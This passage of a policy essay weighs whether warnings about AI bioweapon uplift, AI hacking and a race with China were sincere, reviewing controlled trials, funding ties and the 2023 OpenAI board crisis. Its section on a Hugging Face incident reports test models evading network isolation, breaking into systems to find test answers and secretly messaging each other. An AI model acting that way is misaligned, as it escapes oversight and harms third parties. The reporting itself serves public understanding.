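Suppose 100 people use an AI model to plan a difficult laboratory project, and 60 of them write a good plan. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model helped. If 58 out of 100 similar people write a good plan with only a search engine, the model added almost nothing, but if only 20 do, it added a lot. So an uplift study needs a control group that has the internet but no AI, and the researchers should assign people to the two groups at random.

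The task also has to resemble the part of the work that stops attackers. A multiple-choice test is easy to run, but someone can pass it and still lack laboratory skills. The researchers need an outcome they can measure, such as whether a sample meets a fixed standard, and the people measuring it shouldn't know which group produced the sample.

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous critic 1a3orn, sets out two related requirements for anyone who wants to restrict a model. Under the "principle of substitution", they should show that the model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. Under the "blocker principle", they should also show that a lack of information is what stops people from making bioweapons. For atomic bombs, the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium rather than information, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks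 alone.

### The studies that policy papers cited in 2023

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn followed all of its citations about biological risk. Some led to statements by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had worked with biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than the internet alone would, and that the effect was probably small but growing. Anthropic published this conclusion without the data behind it.

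The experiment policy papers cited most often was a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave general advice about obtaining them. No group tried to find the same information with a search engine, and the researchers didn't discuss how much of it was easy to find online. 1a3orn tried a handful of searches and quickly found most of the alarming material.

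A second study came out that autumn from SecureBio, a nonprofit that employed two of the MIT paper's authors. Its participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level, tried to work out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They used two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta: the ordinary one and one the researchers had tuned to remove its safeguards. The ordinary version mostly refused to help, while the tuned version gave some participants nearly all the key information. But when participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the model themselves to see whether it could supply the missing piece, and they knew what to ask, unlike a novice. This study had no control group either.

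Open Philanthropy had funded much of this chain. 1a3orn counted about $1.4 million for SecureBio, at least $5 million for GovAI, and at least $4 million for the Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the MIT exercise. 1a3orn offered two explanations and thought the truth could lie between them. The foundation may have sincerely wanted to know the answer, and its grantees unfortunately left out the control groups. Or it may have "got what they paid for and what they wanted", meaning citations to support a ban on open models that it already favored.

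Some readers doubted that the funder had directed anything. One had worked for 18 months at a research organization that Open Philanthropy funded, and couldn't remember the foundation asking for a particular finding or, with one exception, a particular project. Another pointed out that the foundation had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon. A funder that wanted only convenient answers would have avoided that institute. But 1a3orn had found no mention of the researcher's paper on the movement's main forums, where it should have been welcome news. This suggests that people in the movement paid more attention to evidence that confirmed their fears, which can happen without instruction from a donor.

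### What the researchers conceded

One of the SecureBio authors, speaking personally, replied in the comments. The author agreed that a control group using Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper didn't show that current open models significantly raised the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. Asked why the team had run the experiment if its real argument was about future models, the author said that policy audiences would have found the point less clear without it.

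That last admission is the strongest support in the exchange for the charge of pretext. The experiment was partly an illustration for lawmakers, who could easily have mistaken it for a measurement. But the author volunteered all this in public within days of the criticism, which would be odd if the warnings were a cover story.

The author stood by the main claim, arguing that language models are useful because they act like cheap expert tutors who can explain an experiment and suggest what to check when it fails. The author added that anyone sure the models won't help terrorists should be willing to bet that they will also have almost no effect on drug research. 1a3orn replied that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology would be nearly as useful to a terrorist as a tutor in weapons, and that closed models would still answer the innocent-sounding questions. Other readers thought that training,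 equipment and patience mattered more than explanations of any kind.

The two sides were often talking about different models. The GovAI paper said in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. One of its defenders complained that nobody serious was claiming this, and that advocates of open models kept pretending otherwise. Another reader replied that a SecureBio author had just claimed that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between existing and future models, but noted that the policy paper described dangers from models that might be many years away and then recommended immediate steps. One of the paper's co-authors said the criticism of its biological citations was valid.

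A SecureBio employee pointed out that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of their reasons. 1a3orn answered that a group asking for laws on the basis of secret information has to be unusually careful with the evidence it does show. Some people inside the movement shared the concern about secrecy. One biosecurity researcher passed on a mentor's warning that advocates who couldn't explain their reasoning were making others suspicious, and that a backlash in the field had already begun.

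### Biosecurity researchers' complaints about the money

Part of that backlash became public on 30 December 2023, when Politico published *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. More than half a dozen skeptical AI and biosecurity researchers told the reporter that money from effective altruists was distorting the debate in Washington. One biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration." Another researcher thought that lawmakers were coming to accept existential risk from AI through repetition, and said, "We skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'"

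Both researchers spoke anonymously, one to avoid a backlash from funders and the other to avoid losing funding. Their fear is some evidence that the field had become dependent on a few donors. Their anonymity also makes their claims hard to check, since readers can't look up what they had studied.

Nancy Connell of Rutgers University told Politico that while she recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", even at the expense of other topics, to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016, and that the foundation had not paid it to work on existential risks. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that critics had called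 its pandemic work speculative until COVID arrived. He added that data on catastrophes that haven't happened will always be limited.

These answers don't fully resolve Connell's complaint, because a center that worked on a subject for years before a grant can still focus on it more afterward. But Connell was describing pressure over which topics to study, and researchers who change topics for a grant may believe everything they then write.

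Deborah Raji, the AI researcher who had criticized licensing, told Politico that the findings of one of the Open Philanthropy-funded studies were "stuff that you can literally Google and find online". Her criticism identified a real weakness, but nobody had yet given the same task to a group using only Google, so neither she nor the researchers could show whether chatbots helped.

Worry about donors' influence on biosecurity predates chatbots. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos objected when Gates began drawing attention to bioterrorism. In 2019, she asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would lead the field to focus on the wrong risks. People in the movement discussed her 2019 article in *What are some reasons people think GCBRs (global catastrophic biological risks) deserve less attention*. One of them took her main argument to be that such catastrophes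 are extremely unlikely, and asked whether it would persuade someone who cares about expected value and the far future. Even if they agreed on the facts, such a person might fund work on a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction, while Lentzos would rather spend the money on likelier dangers.

### Controlled trials in 2024 and 2025

RAND, which had helped draft President Biden's executive order, published the first prominent trial with a control group in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people with varying expertise plan a biological attack on paper. Some used the internet and one of two AI models, while the control group used only the internet. Experts then scored the plans. People using one model did slightly worse than the control group and people using the other did slightly better, but neither difference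 was statistically significant. The models often refused to answer, so the trial may have understated what they could do.

OpenAI reported its own trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave those in the AI group a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. These differences weren't statistically significant either, but the larger gain among experts doesn't fit well with the usual claim that AI helps novices most.

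By 2025 the models were much better, and the results began to change. In March, Anthropic reported that novices wrote somewhat better attack plans with its model than without it, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company said it hadn't established that the model needed them but could no longer rule out that it did. Later that year, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

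Anthropic ran these trials on its own products, and a finding of danger suits a company known for warning about danger, though it also obliges the company to block some customer requests. A reader who distrusts Anthropic has reason to want a trial run by someone else, preferably in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran one at Los Alamos in 2025 with ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory. Those with an AI model seemed to do a little better, but ten people are too few to settle much.

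### The 2026 laboratory trial

Active Site, a Massachusetts nonprofit, ran the largest trial. There was good reason to expect a big effect, because OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026). One of METR's staff helped run the trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modeled part of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers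 turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more striking one later.

That outcome was completion of three core tasks. Almost nobody managed it.

| Share completing the core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
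| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The predictions came from a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, the respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate. They also greatly overestimated how well novices in general would do.

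So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the steps before giving up. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn many novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

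Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Results from newer models

Written exercises in 2026 show much larger effects than laboratory work did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes a study in which novices answering biology questions on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, though they did worse than the models did alone, evidently because they ignored or misused some good advice.

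AI also helped experts in a 2026 trial that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a biological catastrophe when they had AI, against 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, although the judges called no plan fully viable. No published trial seems to have tested experts in a laboratory. This is a serious gap because a trained biologist with bad intentions has much less left to learn than an undergraduate.

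In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered a new explanation of Active Site's result in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), after rereading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because their orders included the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use those materials with a suitable method. Twelve people eventually succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so lack of manual skill may have been a smaller obstacle than the trial seemed to show. Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

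This is plausible, but the 29 may have been the most careful people in the group, and careful people are also better at laboratory work. A skeptic will also notice that SecureBio, which had warned about this danger since 2023, responded to a disappointing trial by finding a reason to expect a worse result next time. Repeating the trial with current models would settle the question.

Companies have started to take the principle of substitution seriously, at least in how they design tests. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the American developer Reflection compared the help Beam gave novices with the help they could get from Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. The aim was to estimate how much risk the release would add, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial was small and again only on paper, but Reflection has begun laboratory trials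 for more capable models.

There is also some evidence from actual use. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases give more reason to study trained users, but they have the same flaw as the MIT exercise, since they can't show what the scientists would have achieved without Claude.

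### Weak, insincere or wrong

The evidence in 2023 was weak. One of the people who produced it agreed that it couldn't support a claim about current models, and controlled trials in 2024 found no significant effect. An adviser who told a senator that year that studies had shown chatbots helping novices make pathogens was misinforming him, and doing so on purpose if she knew the studies had no control groups.

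The case that the warnings were insincere is much weaker. People using bioweapons only as a cover would have little reason to fund experiments that could embarrass them, and good reason to bury the ones that did. RAND published its null result while Open Philanthropy was funding RAND's work on AI. The Active Site trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's account for general readers, stated plainly that AI had given no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure. Open Philanthropy's interest in biological catastrophe also goes back at least to its 2016 grant to the Johns Hopkins center, six years before ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to have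 begun as a pretext for regulating chatbots. Even Representative Ted Lieu, who told Politico that he wasn't sure the threat was real, said of those raising it, "I believe that they believe what they're saying."

The best evidence that the warnings were a pretext is that the recommendations have hardly changed. After the Active Site trial, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urged companies to develop safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them. In October 2026, SecureBio's scientists were still arguing that attackers' inexperience is a poor protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) makes that case from about 60 years of combined laboratory work. If a null result leads to the same advice as a positive one, a suspicious reader will conclude that the advice never depended on the results.

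People who warn that AI could help make bioweapons may be honest even if their position didn't change when last year's models failed to help. If they fear what models will do in two years, that failure gives them no strong reason to relax, particularly when models are improving quickly and nobody can recall an open model after its release. But their real reason is then a forecast, and they should present it as one and say what result would change their minds, instead of citing an experiment whose outcome wouldn't have mattered to them.

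Some people who warned about AI-assisted bioweapons made forecasts that others can check. In 2023, Dario Amodei told Congress that extrapolating two to three years ahead suggested a substantial risk that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" of making a biological weapon, unless companies added safeguards. Two years after his testimony, novices in a well-equipped laboratory, using models without their safety classifiers, did no better on the core tasks than people with a search engine. Three years after it, biologists with doctorates wrote clearly better plans with AI, but the plans were not fully viable. These results don't refute Amodei, because he described a risk and not a certainty, but they suggest that he expected the danger too soon, at least from novices.

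It is harder to judge whether the concern itself was wrong, but the evidence has been shifting in the advocates' favor. Critics in 2023 were right about the models available then. The large gains in the 2026 paper exercises count against those who also expected later models to add little beyond a search engine. It is still unknown how much of that gain would carry over to laboratory work by experienced people using current models.

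Suspicion of the warnings has continued since the argument over control groups ended. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reposted article from September, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wondered whether the latest warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were accurate, a ploy to raise the value of companies about to sell shares, or a distraction from less popular subjects. She guessed the truth was somewhere in the middle. A better laboratory trial could show whether the biological danger is real, but not why a company chose to talk about it.

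## Whether cyber and national-security arguments were a pretext

Researchers have mostly had to use staged trials to test warnings about AI and bioweapons. Warnings about AI and hacking are easier to check against public evidence, because in 2026 governments and companies began reporting real break-ins by AI agents. Warnings about China are the hardest to check, since they are mostly about which country will be stronger years from now.

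### The suspicion about model weights

In December 2023, VentureBeat published a story on why AI companies and think tanks worried about the theft of model weights. Its reporter had interviewed Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, and two of the five people who wrote a RAND report on the subject. The next day, Politico published an article on RAND and the Biden executive order, and the VentureBeat reporter looked up these sources again.

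A second article reported connections to effective altruism that the first had left out. All five RAND authors had strong ties to the movement, and Open Philanthropy had helped pay for their report. Clinton had spoken at an "Existential InfoSec Forum" and ran a book club on information security for people aligned with the movement. The movement's careers organization, 80,000 Hours, recommended securing advanced AI systems as possibly among the most valuable work a person could do.

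People who fear extinction from AI want the most powerful models to stay in a few places where someone can still switch them off. Guarding the models' weights helps with that, and it sounds like ordinary security. The executive order required developers to tell the government how they protected their weights. A suspicious reader could make a strong case that a lawmaker who heard only about spies and terrorists might have unknowingly supported one step in a larger plan.

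Sella Nevo, one of the RAND authors, replied that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI security, so anyone with long experience had probably met them. He added that companies had promised the White House to protect their weights months before his report appeared. This is a good answer to the claim that his report put the idea into the order, but it doesn't explain why a reader had to find the ties through a search engine. Still, running a forum with "existential" in its name does not fit well with a cover-up.

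The following month, VentureBeat asked people outside the movement what they thought. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said language models pose no existential threat, but that Cohere protects its weights because losing them would hurt its business. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs said his company also kept its weights secret for commercial reasons, and doubted that they were "the key enabler of bad actors". Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials there had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington", and that nobody had duped them.

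So a person can want to guard model weights without fearing extinction. But these answers weaken the case for a government rule, because a company with trade secrets already has a reason to lock them up. A rule makes sense only if theft would also hurt other people, as Clinton and Nevo had argued it would when they discussed criminals and hostile states.

### Attacks and discoveries in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to companies that maintain important software so they could fix the flaws first. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

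Anthropic was describing its own product, but outsiders checked part of the work. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Repairs to open-source projects came slowly, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

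Defenders can also use such discoveries, so actual attacks are better evidence for the warnings. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google had seen with a tool that the company believed AI had developed to exploit a previously unknown flaw. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported on attack software that exploited known flaws with no human involved. That month Switzerland confirmed five attacks by AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. Italian officials described agents that broke into many systems within a few hours.

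Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the NCSC added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is limited uplift, because the typical attacker could already have done the same things by hand to fewer victims.

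The NCSC had predicted roughly this in an earlier forecast. It wrote that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on unpatched systems. A state security agency reached this conclusion as part of its normal work, so the warning is hard to call a pretext for preventing extinction.

There is less evidence about the theft of weights. The NCSC attributed the rise to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorized access to closed models. These attackers did not need to steal weights. Shoham was therefore partly right, and the 2026 attacks are better evidence for worrying about open models than for guarding closed ones. Good security may also have prevented some thefts, which a list of attacks would not show.

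### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around controls that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they looked for answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, after Hugging Face detected and reported the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026).

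OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, in August 2026. Agents that were supposed to work separately had left messages for one another and shared what they found. Many already had the correct answer but continued the attack because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had obtained it. The later intrusions did not improve their scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

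OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security breach. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, which is closer to what people who fear losing control of AI have in mind.

The incident is awkward for an adviser who had briefed her senator only about criminals and spies using AI, because it involved neither. She would not have warned him about loss of control, the danger it illustrated, and a reporting law she had helped write around human attackers might not have covered the incident. If she had mentioned that danger in 2024, he would have had a reason in 2026 to think well of her judgment.

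A skeptic can fairly reply that OpenAI had told the models to hack and had weakened their safeguards, and that cheating on a test is very far from ending humanity. OpenAI also benefits when people think its models are powerful. But the incident embarrassed the company, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior and published their own report.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and named the incident as an example.

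### Why security hawks and effective altruists both want export controls

Training an advanced model takes a huge number of specialized chips, and Nvidia, an American company, is their largest maker. The US government can so limit a rival's computing power by controlling where the chips go. Someone who expects AI to decide future wars has an obvious reason to keep the chips from China.

Hausenloy (2025), an independent AI policy researcher, traces this view partly to the first Trump administration, whose 2019 executive order tied AI leadership to national security. Some Biden officials held it too. Shortly before leaving office, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the next few years would determine both whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or America wins the race.

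Hausenloy divides the security hawks into those who want to speed up American development and those who want to obstruct China's. He argues that the more officials fear the technology itself, the more they lean toward obstruction. Someone with that fear has a sincere reason to use the hawks' argument, because if China has fewer chips, American developers have a longer lead and can use some of it to work on safety. Effective altruists also worry about what the Washington Examiner called China's lack of research guardrails.

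Horizon's public profile of a fellow at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau said he had studied how export controls might reduce "converged AI and bio risks". Jason Matheny privately told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls".

China hawks and people who fear extinction from AI would disagree about a treaty that slowed AI development in both the US and China. The hawks want China to stay behind even if AI turns out to be perfectly safe, whereas those who fear extinction might give up export controls in exchange for the treaty. A senator voting for the controls would want to know which of these goals his adviser had.

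### The charge of borrowed language and Nvidia's reply

The argument became bitter in September 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Gizmodo reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the bill as a win for "economic competitiveness and national security". He said every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States couldn't use.

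Nvidia responded to the proposed GAIN AI Act by attacking the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales around the world but had already been rescinded by the Trump administration. A spokesperson said the rule was "based on doomer science fiction", according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025). The company also accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress" of trying to overturn the president's AI Action Plan and "surrender America's chance to lead", according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*.

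Nvidia was suggesting that people who feared AI itself had presented their fears as concern about national security. It offered no evidence in that statement of what anyone believed, and whether Carson's argument about supply was correct did not depend on his views about extinction. Nvidia also had a financial interest, since buyers outside the United States provided about half its revenue in fiscal 2024.

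Better evidence for the charge comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank that doesn't sell chips. Its paper *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill strayed from national security into protectionism and would ration some less advanced chips that Chinese customers could otherwise buy legally. It also argued that the shortage the bill addressed didn't exist, though it relied partly on Nvidia's word for this. Sam Altman has also said that a lack of chips wasn't holding American firms back.

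If these critics are right, an advocate who supported the bill because of a shortage should stop supporting it. One who still supports it has another reason, perhaps fear of China's army or of extinction, and should say which. Supporters who did believe in the shortage were not hiding their motive.

The bill's patriotic wording didn't keep it in the annual defense act. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump to argue against the bill, and lawmakers soon removed it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Huang said he supported export controls in general but that this bill would hurt the United States.

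### How the race argument works against safety rules

Moderated framing can also fail without any exposure. An adviser who persuades a senator that America must beat China has given him a reason to reject her next proposal. The argument runs as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will dominate the others.
2. China will keep going whatever the United States does.
3. Safety rules slow American developers.
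4. Safety rules therefore help China to dominate.

Hausenloy predicted in April 2025 that opponents of regulation would increasingly call regulation capitulation to China. Three months later, the administration's AI Action Plan (annotated in CNAS, 2025) called it "imperative" to win a race for "global dominance". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already reported that Washington had little interest in regulating AI because of the fear of a world dominated by China. By October 2026, according to Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), the administration could treat American primacy as a security imperative and oppose slowing down as "strategically dangerous".

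This argument can also be used against export controls. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, accepts that AI is central to national power and concludes that success depends on American breakthroughs and low regulation, not on slowing China "at the margins".

The conclusion follows only if a rule delays American developers by more than their lead allows. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and both countries otherwise advance at the same speed.

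| Policy | Effect on the 12-month lead |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Helps to keep it, because a thief could erase it overnight |
| Reporting dangerous incidents | Almost none |
| Tests that stop all American work for one month a year | The lead lasts 12 years |
| A two-year halt in the United States alone | China ends up 12 months ahead |
| A two-year halt that both countries obey | None |

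The argument is strong against a long halt by one country but weak against most of the bills Congress has considered. Against a worldwide halt, it relies on the claim that China would cheat, and the strength of that claim depends on how well inspectors could check compliance.

The third step is also doubtful, because accidents cause delays too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and accepted slower research while it repaired its systems. Putting better safeguards in place beforehand might have taken less time.

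The biggest gap is in the first step, because leading the race is worth much less if the winner can't control what it has built. Hausenloy warned that a victory over China would be no use to the United States if it lost control of its most advanced AI in the process. The adviser who has talked only about China can't make this point without bringing up the fear she left out. A candid adviser could have raised it at the first meeting, although the senator might not have believed her.

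Safety advocates probably did little harm by using the argument about a race with China, because politicians would have believed in the race anyway. Axios found that belief common to Trump, Biden and nearly everyone who studies geopolitics. The main drawback for the advocates was that they had no ready answer when opponents used the argument against them.

The administration hasn't followed the argument consistently either. It angered security experts by resuming sales of some Nvidia chips to China in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). A national security memorandum directing agencies to adopt AI faster also required rigorous testing "to protect American warfighters", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Lawfare reported that worry about new models' hacking ability was pushing the White House toward learning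 more about them before release. Security arguments can evidently lead to safeguards when officials recognize the danger themselves.

### Whether being right restored trust

Events have supported the cyber warnings more clearly than the other national-security arguments. AI agents have broken into real systems, while laboratory trials have so far found little benefit from AI for novices trying to make pathogens. The claim that chip controls will keep America safely ahead of China remains a forecast, and attacks by Chinese hackers or anyone else can't show whether it is true.

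Some people reporters had treated with suspicion later gained standing. In 2023, VentureBeat's list of effective altruist connections included Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Helen Toner, who worked there. In July 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Toner, by then the center's executive director, as an expert on what OpenAI should disclose. Nvidia joined Anthropic's project to repair software about seven months after mocking "doomer science fiction". It had good commercial reasons to join, and it could take AI hacking seriously without thinking any better of export controls.

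These are only a few cases, and none includes a measure of trust before and after. There is also evidence on the other side. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax about two months after OpenAI described its models acting without human direction. A senator who now believes the cyber warnings may also credit the NCSC, which had made them without attracting this kind of suspicion.

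VentureBeat's reporter complained that readers hadn't learned about the sources' ties to a movement worried about extinction. Clinton and the RAND researchers could have mentioned those ties in the first interview. Being right about hacking doesn't answer the complaint, because the reporter never denied that criminals might want to steal model weights.

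## How the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 affected suspicion

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Testimony and documents have since shown that the directors' main complaint was that he had misled them, but a popular explanation at the time was that directors who feared AI had staged a coup. Many people in the technology industry therefore already blamed effective altruism for the crisis by December, when VentureBeat's reporter looked for ties to the movement.

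### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held two of the six seats. The other four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

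The next day they announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the decision moments before it took effect. The investment firm Thrive Capital suspended a deal that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion and let employees sell shares. It suggested that the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned.

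By Monday, about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologized. Altman got his job back on 22 November, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

### Why people blamed effective altruism

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had also provided almost all of her Georgetown center's early funding. McCauley also had ties to the movement. In October, Toner had published an academic paper that praised the safety practices of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the later trial that, during the weekend after the firing, the board discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. People already suspicious of the movement could link its main funder to Anthropic through Toner.

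Toner's reply to OpenAI's executives made the suspicion of a hidden agenda easier to believe. The executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever later recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. This was a defensible position for a nonprofit that existed to protect humanity, but it must have alarmed people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

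Altman's advisers offered their own explanation while the board said little. Chris Lehane, who later became OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, insisted that rogue effective altruists had organized a coup. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor and Microsoft director, looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. He told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". When a board dismisses a successful executive overnight, people assume it has found something terrible. If nobody can find it, the directors' unusual beliefs start to look like the explanation.

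Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if Altman's firing was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("EA" is effective altruism, and "decel" is a mocking name for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Roberts (2023) quoted him three days after the firing in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. Roberts also thought it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but called it "a safe bet" that the affair would make it less popular. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* mentioned one director's "deep ties" to the movement and noted that in the first days not even the board would explain itself, so early readers learned more about the directors' beliefs than about what Altman had done.

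### What the people involved later said

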